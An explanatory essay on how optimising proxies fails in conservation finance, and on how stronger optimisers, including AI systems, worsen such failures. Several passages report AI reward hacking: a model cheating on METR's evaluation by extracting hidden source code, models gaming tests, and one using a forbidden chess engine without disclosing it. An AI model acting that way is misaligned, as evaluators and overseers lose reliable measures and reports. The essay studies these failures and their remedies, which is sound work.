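Companies that sell biodiversity credits face the same problem of combining scores. A biodiversity credit is a certificate meant to represent a measured, additional gain for nature. In the CAPTAIN simulations, Silvestro and colleagues defined one credit as one species moving from a threatened to a non-threatened category. They estimated that the 0.1 plan would be as profitable as the carbon-only plan if such a credit sold for 0.8 times the price of a carbon credit, in their invented units. The plans with more weight on species needed 2.6 to 3.5 times the carbon price.

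That definition repeats the threshold problem of the Red List Index. Under the simulator's rules, a species yields a credit once restored cells where it lives cover enough of its natural range: 10% for a Vulnerable species, 25% for an Endangered one and 50% for a Critically Endangered one. Moving a species from Critically Endangered to Endangered earns nothing. A developer paid this way would start with the Vulnerable species, even though the planner's reward weights Critically Endangered species four times as heavily.

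*What is a unit of nature?* (Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the methods that credit sellers had published by the end of July 2024. Under almost all of them, credits are sold by the hectare, and the methods that give a site a numerical score nearly always combine several metrics into what some call a "basket". Most divide each metric by a target, an estimate of its value in an undamaged ecosystem, and then take a mean, median or sum of the results. If a site has 15 of the 30 species in the target, its species score is 0.5. A restoration project may earn, for example, one credit per hectare for each 1% gain.

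Averaging a basket of metrics can reduce random error. Suppose each metric has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale of 100, and the errors are independent. The mean of four such metrics has an error of only 5 points, which halves regressional failure but doesn't eliminate it. If nothing changes on the land, the measured change between two surveys still has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A seller who issues credits for rises and cancels none for falls will issue 2.8 credits per hectare on average for this noise. Many methods hold back 20% of credits as a reserve against uncertainty, which would still leave 2.3. Wauchope and colleagues call issuing credits for random error "commodifying noise", and only a few of the methods they reviewed tried to allow for it.

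A mean also lets a gain in one metric hide a loss in another. Suppose a restored wetland starts with scores of 0.5 for the number of bird species, the breeding pairs of one rare bird and the structure of the vegetation. Five years later the scores are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.75. The mean has risen from 0.5 to 0.55, so the project sells five credits per hectare, although the rare bird has lost four-fifths of its pairs. The median rises even more, from 0.5 to 0.75. Wauchope and colleagues note that rules about which metrics may offset each other exist but are probably too complex for credit methods. A simple partial remedy is to use the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Here it falls from 0.5 to 0.39, so the project would earn no credits.

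Sellers can choose convenient targets however the metrics are averaged. Three new species raise the score by 10 points if the target is 30 species, but by 15 if it is 20. Sellers may base the target on nearby intact sites, models, expert opinion or historical records, which can give different targets. Developers of avoided-deforestation projects had a similar choice of baselines. A seller can also leave out metrics that seem likely to fall. Wauchope and colleagues describe these choices as openings for gaming and cite gaming in carbon markets and earlier biodiversity offsets, but they don't claim that credit sellers have used these openings.

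The largest gap is in the baseline. All but one of the restoration methods in the review assume that the site would have stayed as it was without the project, and the exception adjusts for an expected decline. Much degraded land recovers by itself after farmers leave, and its owners, like those of remote forests, would tend to enrol first. Few methods compare a project with similar land elsewhere, and those that do measure the comparison land only once. Satellites can supply that comparison for forest loss but not for birds or beetles. Adding more metrics to the basket won't correct the baseline, since most would rise together on land that was already recovering.

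## Which failures grow with a stronger optimiser

The learned planners in the previous section were fairly weak at searching, and one lost to a simple rule. Later planners will probably search better. Whether that helps wildlife depends on what improves, because "stronger" can mean at least four things. A program that ranks forests for an agency to protect can serve as an example.

- Harder selection: the program scores a million forests instead of a thousand and still keeps ten, so the ten have more extreme scores. This mainly widens regressional failure.
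- A wider range of actions: the program may also propose plans that nobody has tried, such as planting 4,000 trees per hectare. This invites extremal failure.
- More power to intervene: the agency lets the program send out patrols, run hatcheries or decide where the cameras go. This opens the way to causal failure.
- Better modelling of whoever does the measuring: the program predicts how an auditor or a satellite will score a plan, including their mistakes. This makes adversarial failure easier.

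No AI system seems to be managing a real ecosystem on its own authority. The planners in the previous section have run only in simulation, and people caused the failures in the five conservation cases, sometimes using satellites and statistical models. The evidence about stronger optimisers comes from mathematics, simulated traffic and epidemics, and language models, so applying it to forests and fisheries is extrapolation.

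### Searching more forests

In the first section's example with normal errors, the top 1% of forests by score had a mean goal of 1.9, half their mean score. If a program kept only the top one in a million, the mean goal would be 3.5. Selection that is 10,000 times stricter nearly doubles both the goal and the gap between score and goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. They distinguish three forms of the law by what happens to the goal as the threshold on the metric keeps rising. In the benign form, the metric gradually loses its ability to rank the top scorers, but the goal keeps improving. In the weak form the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

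Their model also lets the error depend on the goal. If both follow normal curves, then at high scores

goal / score ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if good places tend to be overrated. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the ratio is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error does.

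Avoided-deforestation baselines may not meet that condition. Their errors were large compared with the forest loss that projects could have prevented, and reference regions with heavy clearing may overstate the threat most for remote forests, where there is the least loss to prevent. With invented values of a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, so each extra point of claimed savings comes with a quarter of a point less real savings. Estimating the real values would require comparing each project's claimed savings with an independent estimate.

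Normal curves also make huge errors almost impossible. An error is heavy-tailed if huge values are rare but much more common than a normal curve allows. Imagine 10,000 forests whose true values follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A satellite measures them all perfectly except for ten random forests, where a fault adds 20 points to the reading. If a fund buys the 1,000 forests with the highest readings, their mean true value is 1.7. If it buys only the top 100, the mean rises to 2.4. If it buys the top 20, half of them are misread forests and the mean falls back to 1.7. If it buys the top ten, all of them are misread forests and the expected mean is 0.

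This fund could discard any reading above 5, but real errors rarely separate so neatly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies a smoother case, in which the goal lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so that its probability density falls as 1/x^β. At first, stricter selection raises the mean goal, but then the mean falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. The reason is that if a forest with goal g has passed a high threshold m, its score exceeds the threshold on average by

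(m − g) / (β − 2)

With β = 4 and a threshold of 5, accepted forests with a goal value of 1 exceed the threshold by 2 points on average, and those with a goal value of 0 exceed it by 2.5. The worst accepted forests therefore have the highest average scores.

Other errors do less damage. With an exponential error, whose tail is heavier than a normal curve's but lighter than a power law's, the goal rises as optimisation gets stronger and then levels off. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the highest scores. That could be true of avoided deforestation if a few threatened forests account for most of the preventable loss.

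The paper also gives a rough rule for small power-law errors. A buyer should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal over all candidates. The minimum share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, a planner that restores the best 30% of cells would need a correlation of about 0.96. The rank correlation between carbon and species across the planet was 0.82, although nobody has shown that its errors follow a power law.

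How the error relates to the goal can matter more than the thickness of the error's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. As the threshold m rises, the gap between the expected goal and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes how quickly the error's tail thins out. Doubling the threshold cuts this gap to a quarter if b is 3 and to an eighth if b is 4, so the expected goal falls faster when the error has a thinner tail.

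A program can also create such errors by changing the thing it was tested on. *On Goodhart's law* simulates a company choosing among 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The company's test underestimates how addictive the content is. Although the test score and the user's true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, the version with the highest test score achieves a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The paper calls this result suggestive, not compelling. An AI land planner would face a similar problem, because its designers test it on maps of a landscape that it will then change.

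### Plans that nobody has tried

In two 2022 experiments, researchers deliberately increased the optimisation pressure. The programs they used were far weaker than today's, so the results are mainly useful for showing the pattern of failure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated one language model's scores for answers as the true goal. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate that scoring, using 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the original model's scores rose and then fell.

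For the simplest kind of optimisation, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The researchers fitted the formula with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak. Since d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, if keeping the best of ten answers gave the highest true score, keeping the best of about 740 would be no better than taking the first answer.

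Regressional failure with normal errors could not produce this fall. The paper attributes it mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike any the imitator saw in training.

The decline in those experiments was gradual. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found sudden declines. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing a video game. They trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks got stronger, and for four of these it fell sharply at a certain size.

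In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. For example, if merging slows all 20 cars from 100 to 90 kilometres per hour, the average speed is 90. If one car stops and the other 19 stay at 100, the average is 95, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey. Average speed was a reasonable guide to journey time while every car was moving, but not once the larger networks stopped one.

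A stronger network did no harm in the other four cases. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying in the air while firing as little as possible, and judged it by the normal game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some networks learned to exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran, which earned a high reward for doing nothing.

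The two experiments' results on size seem to conflict, because in the language experiments a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Only two sizes were tested, however, and both models were answering questions. In the traffic task, larger networks settled on a manoeuvre that small ones never did. A larger network may therefore be dangerous mostly when it makes new plans reachable. If so, an agency that pilots a small planner on its forests might see no warning of what a larger one would do under the same reward, though this extrapolates from a simulated motorway.

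### More levers

Causal failure can occur only when an optimiser can raise the proxy without advancing the goal, as when releasing hatchery fish raises the salmon count. Each new capability may give the optimiser another way to do this.

Suppose each power an agency gives a program has an independent 5% chance of offering a shortcut, meaning a way to raise the score that is easier than anything that helps the goal. With 20 such powers, the chance of at least one shortcut is 64%, and a good optimiser will find it. These figures are invented, but they show why a program that also runs hatcheries, fishing quotas and camera sites is harder to check than one that only ranks land.

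Finer control can also do harm without lowering the score. Pan and colleagues first limited a traffic-control network to coarse acceleration steps, then allowed finer ones. The reward stayed about the same, but the true result got worse.

They also tried measuring speed only near where cars merged, and the true result fell in that test too. They compare this flaw to a city that monitors its highways and pushes congestion onto side streets. Leakage from a forest project works the same way.

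### Gaming the program, and the program's own gaming

People outside an automated manager can raise its score by feeding it flattering information, and the program itself can find ways to score well without doing the task. Making the program more capable affects these two problems differently, so they need separate treatment.

An agency that becomes more selective without becoming better at checking makes gaming more profitable. In the example of the 10,000 forests, the ten faulty readings could instead be ten owners who have learned how to add 20 points to their scores. These owners get a tenth of the places if the program keeps 100 forests, and all of them if it keeps only ten.

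People who game the metrics may also have strong optimisers. In the section on avoided deforestation, a developer who submitted the highest of ten baselines would claim an annual loss of almost 1.8% for a forest losing 1%. If software drafted a thousand baselines and the developer submitted the highest, the claim would rise to 2.6%, assuming the errors are independent and normal. Verra's newer method prevents this particular kind of gaming.

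The evidence about programs exploiting their own scores comes from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted no adversarial failure in its results because its models were not capable enough for such strategies, and said its formulas might break down once models could use them. Language models have since become capable of such strategies.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes with 50% success. In some runs the model scored by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade, which METR calls cheating. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code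 that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

The result depends on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

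METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The largest is more than 20 times the smallest, and the whole difference comes from how the evaluators judged the same behaviour. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR also thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours implausible as a measure of ability. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

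For a forest-planning program, the equivalent would be to choose plots where the auditor's satellite overestimates carbon, without being told which plots those were. An agency that checked only the score would conclude that the program was planning very well. The METR evaluators could read what the model did in each run, but the agency might not be able to.

More capable models do not always cheat more. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested recent models for reward hacking, which means scoring well without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, and 62.8% for Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training and rules evidently matter a great deal, at least in the test's 25 scenarios.

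Part of the apparent cheating may also come from vague instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine within reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never mentioned it in its final answer. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a very small sample, but the case resembles a forest agency that pays for "forest" without saying how many trees count as one.

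A low rate can also mean that a model hides its cheating better. METR warned that if later models showed far fewer visible faults, it might worry more, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. This makes its 0.8% rate harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the rate is false. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese report on the Gray Swan results, adds that Anthropic found in August that models which learn to cheat in training later develop more serious misbehaviour. If that holds for planners, an agency could not assume that small exploits of one reward are harmless.

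### Where the five cases fall

The table shows the kind of strength that would probably make each conservation failure worse.

| Case | Main mechanism | Strength that matters most | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided-deforestation credits | Regressional and adversarial | Harder selection, modelling of the registry | More credits from overstated baselines | Overstated baselines documented; programs extrapolated |
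| Carbon density as a guide to species | Extremal | Wider range of actions | Dense plantations with few species | Bend measured in Pará; planting by programs extrapolated |
| Regrowth credits in dry Australia | Causal | Harder selection of cheap land | More land enrolled where forest won't grow | Missing forest documented; owners' motives and programs conjectural |
| Species indices and animal counts | Causal | More power to intervene | More hatchery fish, or species pushed just over a threshold | Hatchery share of salmon documented; index only argued |
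| Protected-area coverage | Adversarial motive, causal mechanism | Harder selection of cheap land | More parks where nothing was under threat | Biased siting documented; programs extrapolated |

The failure per hectare in Australia depends least on the optimiser's strength. Landholders there didn't need a clever search to earn credits, and so few of the credits seem genuine that a stronger optimiser could hardly make the average hectare much worse. But it could enrol many more hectares if the rules allowed it.

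Protected-area coverage has more room to get worse as a target, because today's parks do prevent some clearing. Officials choose sites partly out of habit, local politics and affection for particular places, so they sometimes protect a threatened forest. A program told to reach 30% coverage at the lowest cost would choose without these influences, and could come much closer to selecting only parks that prevent no clearing.

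Selecting harder for carbon density does little extra harm by itself, because among dense forests it is about as good as choosing at random. The large loss comes when the program is also allowed to plant single-species stands, which the CAPTAIN planners couldn't do.

### When capability goes into measuring

A stronger program could also reduce the error. In the example with normal distributions, halving the standard deviation of the error raises the mean goal of the top 1% of forests from 1.9 to 2.4. With the old instruments, the fund would have to select only the top 0.1% to get the same improvement. A program that reads satellite images, soil maps and field notes together might well halve the error for carbon. The same search would then do more good and less harm.

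The language experiments support this. When the optimised model's size was fixed, larger imitators of the judge, or imitators trained on more comparisons, reached higher true scores and lost less to over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, imitators of every size learned almost nothing. That threshold won't apply to ecology, but imitators there will also need enough data, and field surveys like the one in Pará are slow.

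Greater capability could also help identify causes. A program with authority over many rivers could stop hatchery releases in some, continue them in others and learn which actions affect the goal, though the same authority makes causal failure possible. A program rewarded for this year's count would have no reason to stop any releases, so its designers would have to reward the experiment.

Detecting gaming is the most promising use of AI. A program could compare the submitted baseline with the approved alternatives for every project in a registry and flag developers who always choose from the generous end. Swinfield and colleagues could make this comparison for only some projects. Such checking can change results greatly. In METR's evaluation, catching the cheating cut the estimate from over 270 hours to 11.3.

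Better information can make the result worse if the reward is wrong. In the epidemic simulation, the reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out their political cost. Pan and colleagues increased the number of random tests in the population, which gave the network more accurate information about the disease. Its reward stayed about the same, and the true result got slightly worse. The sharper carbon map in the section on carbon density had a similar effect.

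Designing a better metric is harder than measuring the old one more accurately, and recent models still seem weak at it. One of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), required models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The same report says that progress continues on tasks where software can check the answer, which suits reinforcement learning. Software can't quickly check progress towards a conservation goal such as fewer extinctions.

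The case for a more capable optimiser is therefore strongest where someone eventually measures the goal. Satellites record which forests people cleared, so a program that forecasts clearing can learn from its mistakes within a few years. But at Bonneville Dam, a program could learn to predict the salmon count almost perfectly and still have no information about which unmarked fish had hatchery parents.

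## Objectives that allow for uncertainty, and rules against gaming

Most conservation managers have to buy land, issue credits or set quotas years before anyone can measure the goal. They can still allow for errors in the proxy in these decisions and make the proxy harder for other people to exploit. No available remedy works on all four mechanisms, and the cautious ones give up some real benefits.

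### Shrinking the best estimates

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. If three projects are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high.

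This is regressional failure, and the remedy is the Bayes estimate from the first section, which moves each score towards the average. There, the correction left the ranking alone because every score was equally noisy. It changes the choice when some sites are better measured than others. Suppose a fund knows from past projects that protecting a site prevents 100 hectares of clearing on average, with a standard deviation of 20. It has estimates for four new sites, all with invented figures:

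| Site | Estimate (hectares) | Standard error | Shrunk estimate | Lower bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 112 | 94 |
| B | 145 | 20 | 122.5 | 112 |
| C | 135 | 10 | 128 | 119 |
| D | 125 | 5 | 123.5 | 117 |

Shrinking multiplies each estimate's distance from 100 by 20² / (20² + error²), so site A keeps only a fifth of its 60 extra hectares, while site D keeps 94% of its 25. If the fund can afford two sites and uses the raw estimates, it buys A and B, expects to save 305 hectares and on average saves 234.5. If it uses the shrunk estimates, it buys C and D, expects to save 251.5 hectares and on average saves that amount, which is 17 more than with A and B.

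The fund needs a trustworthy average to shrink estimates towards. If forecasts for a whole country are too high, as the old Brazilian baselines were, and the fund calculates its average from them, shrinking preserves the error. The method also can't correct for a developer who drafts ten baselines and submits the highest, because the fund doesn't know about the other nine.

### Crediting less than the estimate

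A carbon registry could instead credit only the lower end of each estimate's likely range. In the earlier example, each forest would lose 1% a year, and developers' estimates of that loss had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Projects that enrolled because their estimate was above 1% sold credits for 1.4% on average. A registry that credits only the lower 90% bound subtracts 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64 points, from each estimate, so the same projects sell credits for 0.76% on average. That is less than the 1% they save if they stop all clearing.

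Even a developer whose estimate is exactly right would lose income. After saving 1%, it could sell credits for only 0.36%, so nearly two-thirds of the benefit would earn nothing, and some good projects would no longer cover their costs. But developers would also have a reason to measure better, because halving the error would raise this developer's credits to 0.68%.

The bound only partly protects buyers. A developer who submits the highest of ten baselines still gets 1.13% after the deduction, and one who uses software to draft a thousand gets about 2%. The deduction also covers only the errors included in its calculation. A registry that counted errors in measuring trees but not in the baseline would leave out what evaluators found to be the larger problem.

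Insurance pools deal with carbon released after credits are sold. Suppose 100 equal projects each have a 10% chance of burning down, and each puts a fifth of its credits into a shared pool instead of selling them. The pool can cover the losses unless more than 20 projects burn. If the fires are independent, the chance that more than 20 burn is less than one in a thousand. If a single drought decides whether they all burn, the chance is one in ten, although the average loss is the same.

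In a 2022 study of California's forest-offset programme, Badgley and colleagues estimated that in less than ten years, wildfires had used up at least 95% of the pool of credits set aside for a century of fires. Such a pool also can't make up for a generous baseline, because the forest in a project with one is still standing and nobody has a loss to report.

Andrew Balmford and colleagues proposed a less wasteful form of caution in 2023. An evaluator first estimates how much carbon a project has kept out of the air by comparing it with similar land. The evaluator then makes a deliberately pessimistic forecast of when that carbon will return to the air, and credits the project only for the value of the delay. If later monitoring shows that the forest has outlasted the forecast, the developer earns more credits.

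A simplified version of the calculation gives the value of a temporary tonne as a share of a permanent one:

share = 1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + d))^T

where T is the number of years before release, g is the yearly growth in the damage that a tonne does, and d is the discount rate. With invented values of 2% for g and 3% for d, a tonne that stays out of the air for 30 years is worth 25% of a permanent one. If the forest is still standing after 30 years and the evaluator expects it to last another 30, the share rises to 44%. The developer thus recovers some of what caution held back, though somebody has to keep monitoring the forest for decades. Balmford and colleagues' preliminary analyses suggested that such credits could still compete on price. The scheme still needs a baseline, but an evaluator estimates it afterwards from real land.

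### Planning for the worst plausible goal

Planners who choose reserves can also ask how far off an estimate could be before a site falls below a required minimum. Suppose the fund needs every site it buys to prevent at least 110 hectares of clearing. Site D would still qualify if its estimate were too high by three standard errors, C by 2.5, B by 1.75 and A by 1.25. A planner who wants the most robust choice buys D first, even though D is expected to prevent 4.5 fewer hectares of clearing than C.

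The choice of minimum affects which sites the method favours. If the fund needs 130 hectares, D's estimate falls short, C's can be wrong by only half a standard error, and A's and B's by three-quarters. The method then favours A and B, the two worst-measured sites, because only a large error in the fund's favour could meet such an ambitious target.

Researchers in reinforcement learning apply worst-case reasoning to the reward itself. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as how people normally drive. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a proxy reward correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations the reference policy reaches. Reward hacking then means that optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy does. Average speed in the earlier motorway task is one such proxy.

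The remedy in that paper subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the program against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They prove that the program's true reward will exceed the reference policy's by at least

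r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

where P is the program's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy.

Applied to forests, the formula shows how quickly such a guarantee disappears. Suppose a fund used to buy forests at random, so that random buying is the reference policy, and now buys only the highest-scoring share, q. Then D is 1/q − 1. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8 between score and goal, the gains in standard deviations of the goal are:

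| Forests bought | Mean score | Average gain if errors are normal | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Top third | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

A fund that relied only on the guarantee would buy about the top third and give up most of the gain it could make if the errors were normally distributed. Buying the top 1% instead would leave it with no protection if the few highest scores came from large errors, as in the earlier example of the faulty satellite.

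Liu and colleagues tested their worst-case method on five simulated tasks, setting the reference policy's true reward to zero. In traffic, the worst plausible result was about −19,600 for an earlier, penalty-based method and −268 for theirs. But under the true reward, the worst-case method scored about a quarter lower than the earlier one in traffic (12.70 against 16.91) and about a third lower in a language-model task (5.38 against 8.30). In the epidemic task it scored 1.25, while the earlier method did worse than the reference policy, at −1.04. The comparison slightly favours the earlier method, because its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which designers wouldn't know in practice.

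Even so, the worst-case figure for the new method was below zero in all five tasks. The theorem therefore couldn't rule out that the program would do worse than the reference policy, although the program's actual reward was higher.

The method also depends on the assumed correlation. In the traffic test, Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. Of the settings up to 0.8, the program beat the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. At lower values it allowed for implausible rewards, and at higher values it relied too much on the proxy. They could still select 0.3 without seeing the true reward, because that setting had the best worst-case result.

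Another version assumes that the designers know which features the true reward depends on, but not how much each one counts. Caution lowered its score much less, to 16.46 in the traffic task, and it scored highest in the epidemic task, at 3.65. Its worst-case score was positive in both tasks under that assumption, but became negative in both when Liu and colleagues let the true reward include features the designers had left out.

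These methods address regressional and extremal failure, but only for situations that the reference policy reaches. Outcomes elsewhere are unknown, so a cautious program avoids untried plans, such as planting 4,000 trees per hectare, and cannot find out whether they would be better. It may also fail to recognise unfamiliar situations. The neural network meant to detect them found none in the epidemic and insulin tasks, possibly because it missed rare ones.

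### Evaluators that share a mistake

Designers can also combine several learned scoring models into an ensemble, so that a program can't succeed by exploiting one model's quirks. In the experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), ensembles almost always beat a single model. When the program only picked the best of many answers, using the lowest score any model gave each answer, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between models, prevented over-optimisation entirely. A plain average didn't prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving the program away from its original version.

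Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that separately trained models associated the same features with quality, so a program could exploit all the models at once. The models also agreed too much on answers far from their training data, where disagreement would have been a useful warning.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth

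J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In one of their tests, four evaluators were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which a hundred evaluators would be worth only 1.8. Four independent evaluators would halve the typical error of their average, but these four would reduce it by only 18%. The same applies to a basket of biodiversity metrics when one wet year raises all of them.

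Comparing evaluators with each other can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose four satellite maps all underestimate the carbon in a dense forest by 50 tonnes. They would give the same readings if the forest had 50 tonnes less carbon and all four maps were right. Only an outside measurement, such as a field survey, can distinguish the two cases.

In Afrin and Shihab's main test, five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths questions. Together they chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the evaluators was better than a plain average at choosing correct answers. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so the result may not hold for better models.

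They also used outside checks to try to certify an upper limit on the remaining error. With 80 pairs of checked answers, the limit they could prove was too wide to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would need about 100,000 pairs. Ferreira and colleagues surveyed only 234 forest sites in Pará, so an ecological certificate of this kind is a long way off.

### Picking at random among good plans

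Quantilisation limits how hard a program searches. The program ranks the options in a trusted set by their proxy score, then picks one at random from the top share, q, instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the original proposal, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The announcement illustrates the danger of searching without such a limit with a program told to make money on the stock market, whose objective takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

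In the earlier example, a satellite overestimated ten of 10,000 forests by 20 points. A fund that buys the highest-scoring forest is sure to get one of those ten, and the forest's expected true value is 0. A fund that picks one forest at random from the top 100 has a 10% chance of getting one of the ten, and the forest's expected true value is 2.4.

The method guarantees that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it is in the trusted set. Misread forests make up 0.1% of that set, so picking from the top 1% can raise their chance to at most 10%, which is their chance here. If the fund picks from only the top ten, the limit rises to 100%, and all ten are misread.

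The limit applies to each choice separately. A planner that chooses land in 30 steps, as the CAPTAIN planners did, could pick from the better half of the options at every step and still make some complete plans about a billion times more likely than they are in the trusted set. Ranking and drawing whole plans would be safer.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea on a small grid. Between one and four squares gave a real reward of 0.9, while one faulty square gave a reported reward of 1 but a real reward of 0. An ordinary learning program got a high reported reward but a low real one. The quantilising program got a similar reported reward and a much higher real one, though its results varied more from run to run.

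*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilisation with full optimisation and with plain imitation of people's play in three simulated games. The full optimiser gamed the proxy in all three, and the quantilisers did better. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the fully optimised robot leaned forward until it fell over.

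Quantilisers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they imitated the top 1% of human attempts. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how far an option's true reward can exceed its proxy score. Without any limits on the hidden part of the reward, only imitation has a guarantee.

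Someone also has to supply the trusted set. Demski and Garrabrant ask where it would come from and how to choose the share, q, since lowering q seems to improve performance until the method suddenly fails. They add that a quantilising program has no particular reason to keep this restraint if it improves itself or builds other programs.

Past conservation decisions are an obvious source of trusted plans, but they are biased too. If the proxy is coverage per dollar, the highest-scoring tenth of past parks would mostly be on remote land, and a quantiliser that picked one at random would still protect forest that nobody was about to clear. Quantilisation helps with rare, extreme errors, so it mainly remedies regressional and extremal failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, also concludes that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable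 reward.

### Making a metric harder to game

These remedies treat errors as a property of the measurements or the model, but people who exploit a metric look for its errors and change their behaviour when the rules change. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists ways to design metrics with such people in mind. It supports them with reasoning and examples, but doesn't measure how much each one reduces gaming.

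Keeping a metric secret makes it harder to game. For example, an agency could hide the location of its audit plots so that landowners can't look after only those plots. Manheim warns that people gradually work out a secret metric by seeing who gets rewarded, and that officials who are judged by the results may leak the details. Secrecy also undermines trust, and it can keep outsiders from checking a scheme, as it did in Australia until 2023.

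If an evaluator picks the comparison land after a project has ended, the developer can't shop for a favorable baseline. But the developer has to wait years to learn what the project earned, and others may see the evaluator's discretion as unfair or try to bribe the evaluator. Manheim suggests that someone not directly involved should make any choices made after the fact, and that these should cover only part of the metric, such as the weights.

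**Randomisation.** In the earlier example, a developer who may pick the highest of ten baselines gets a baseline of almost 1.8% for a forest that would lose 1%. If the registry instead picks one of the ten at random after the developer has committed to the project, the average baseline is 1%. If developers can see the draw before committing, those with low draws will leave, and the average among the rest rises to 1.4%.

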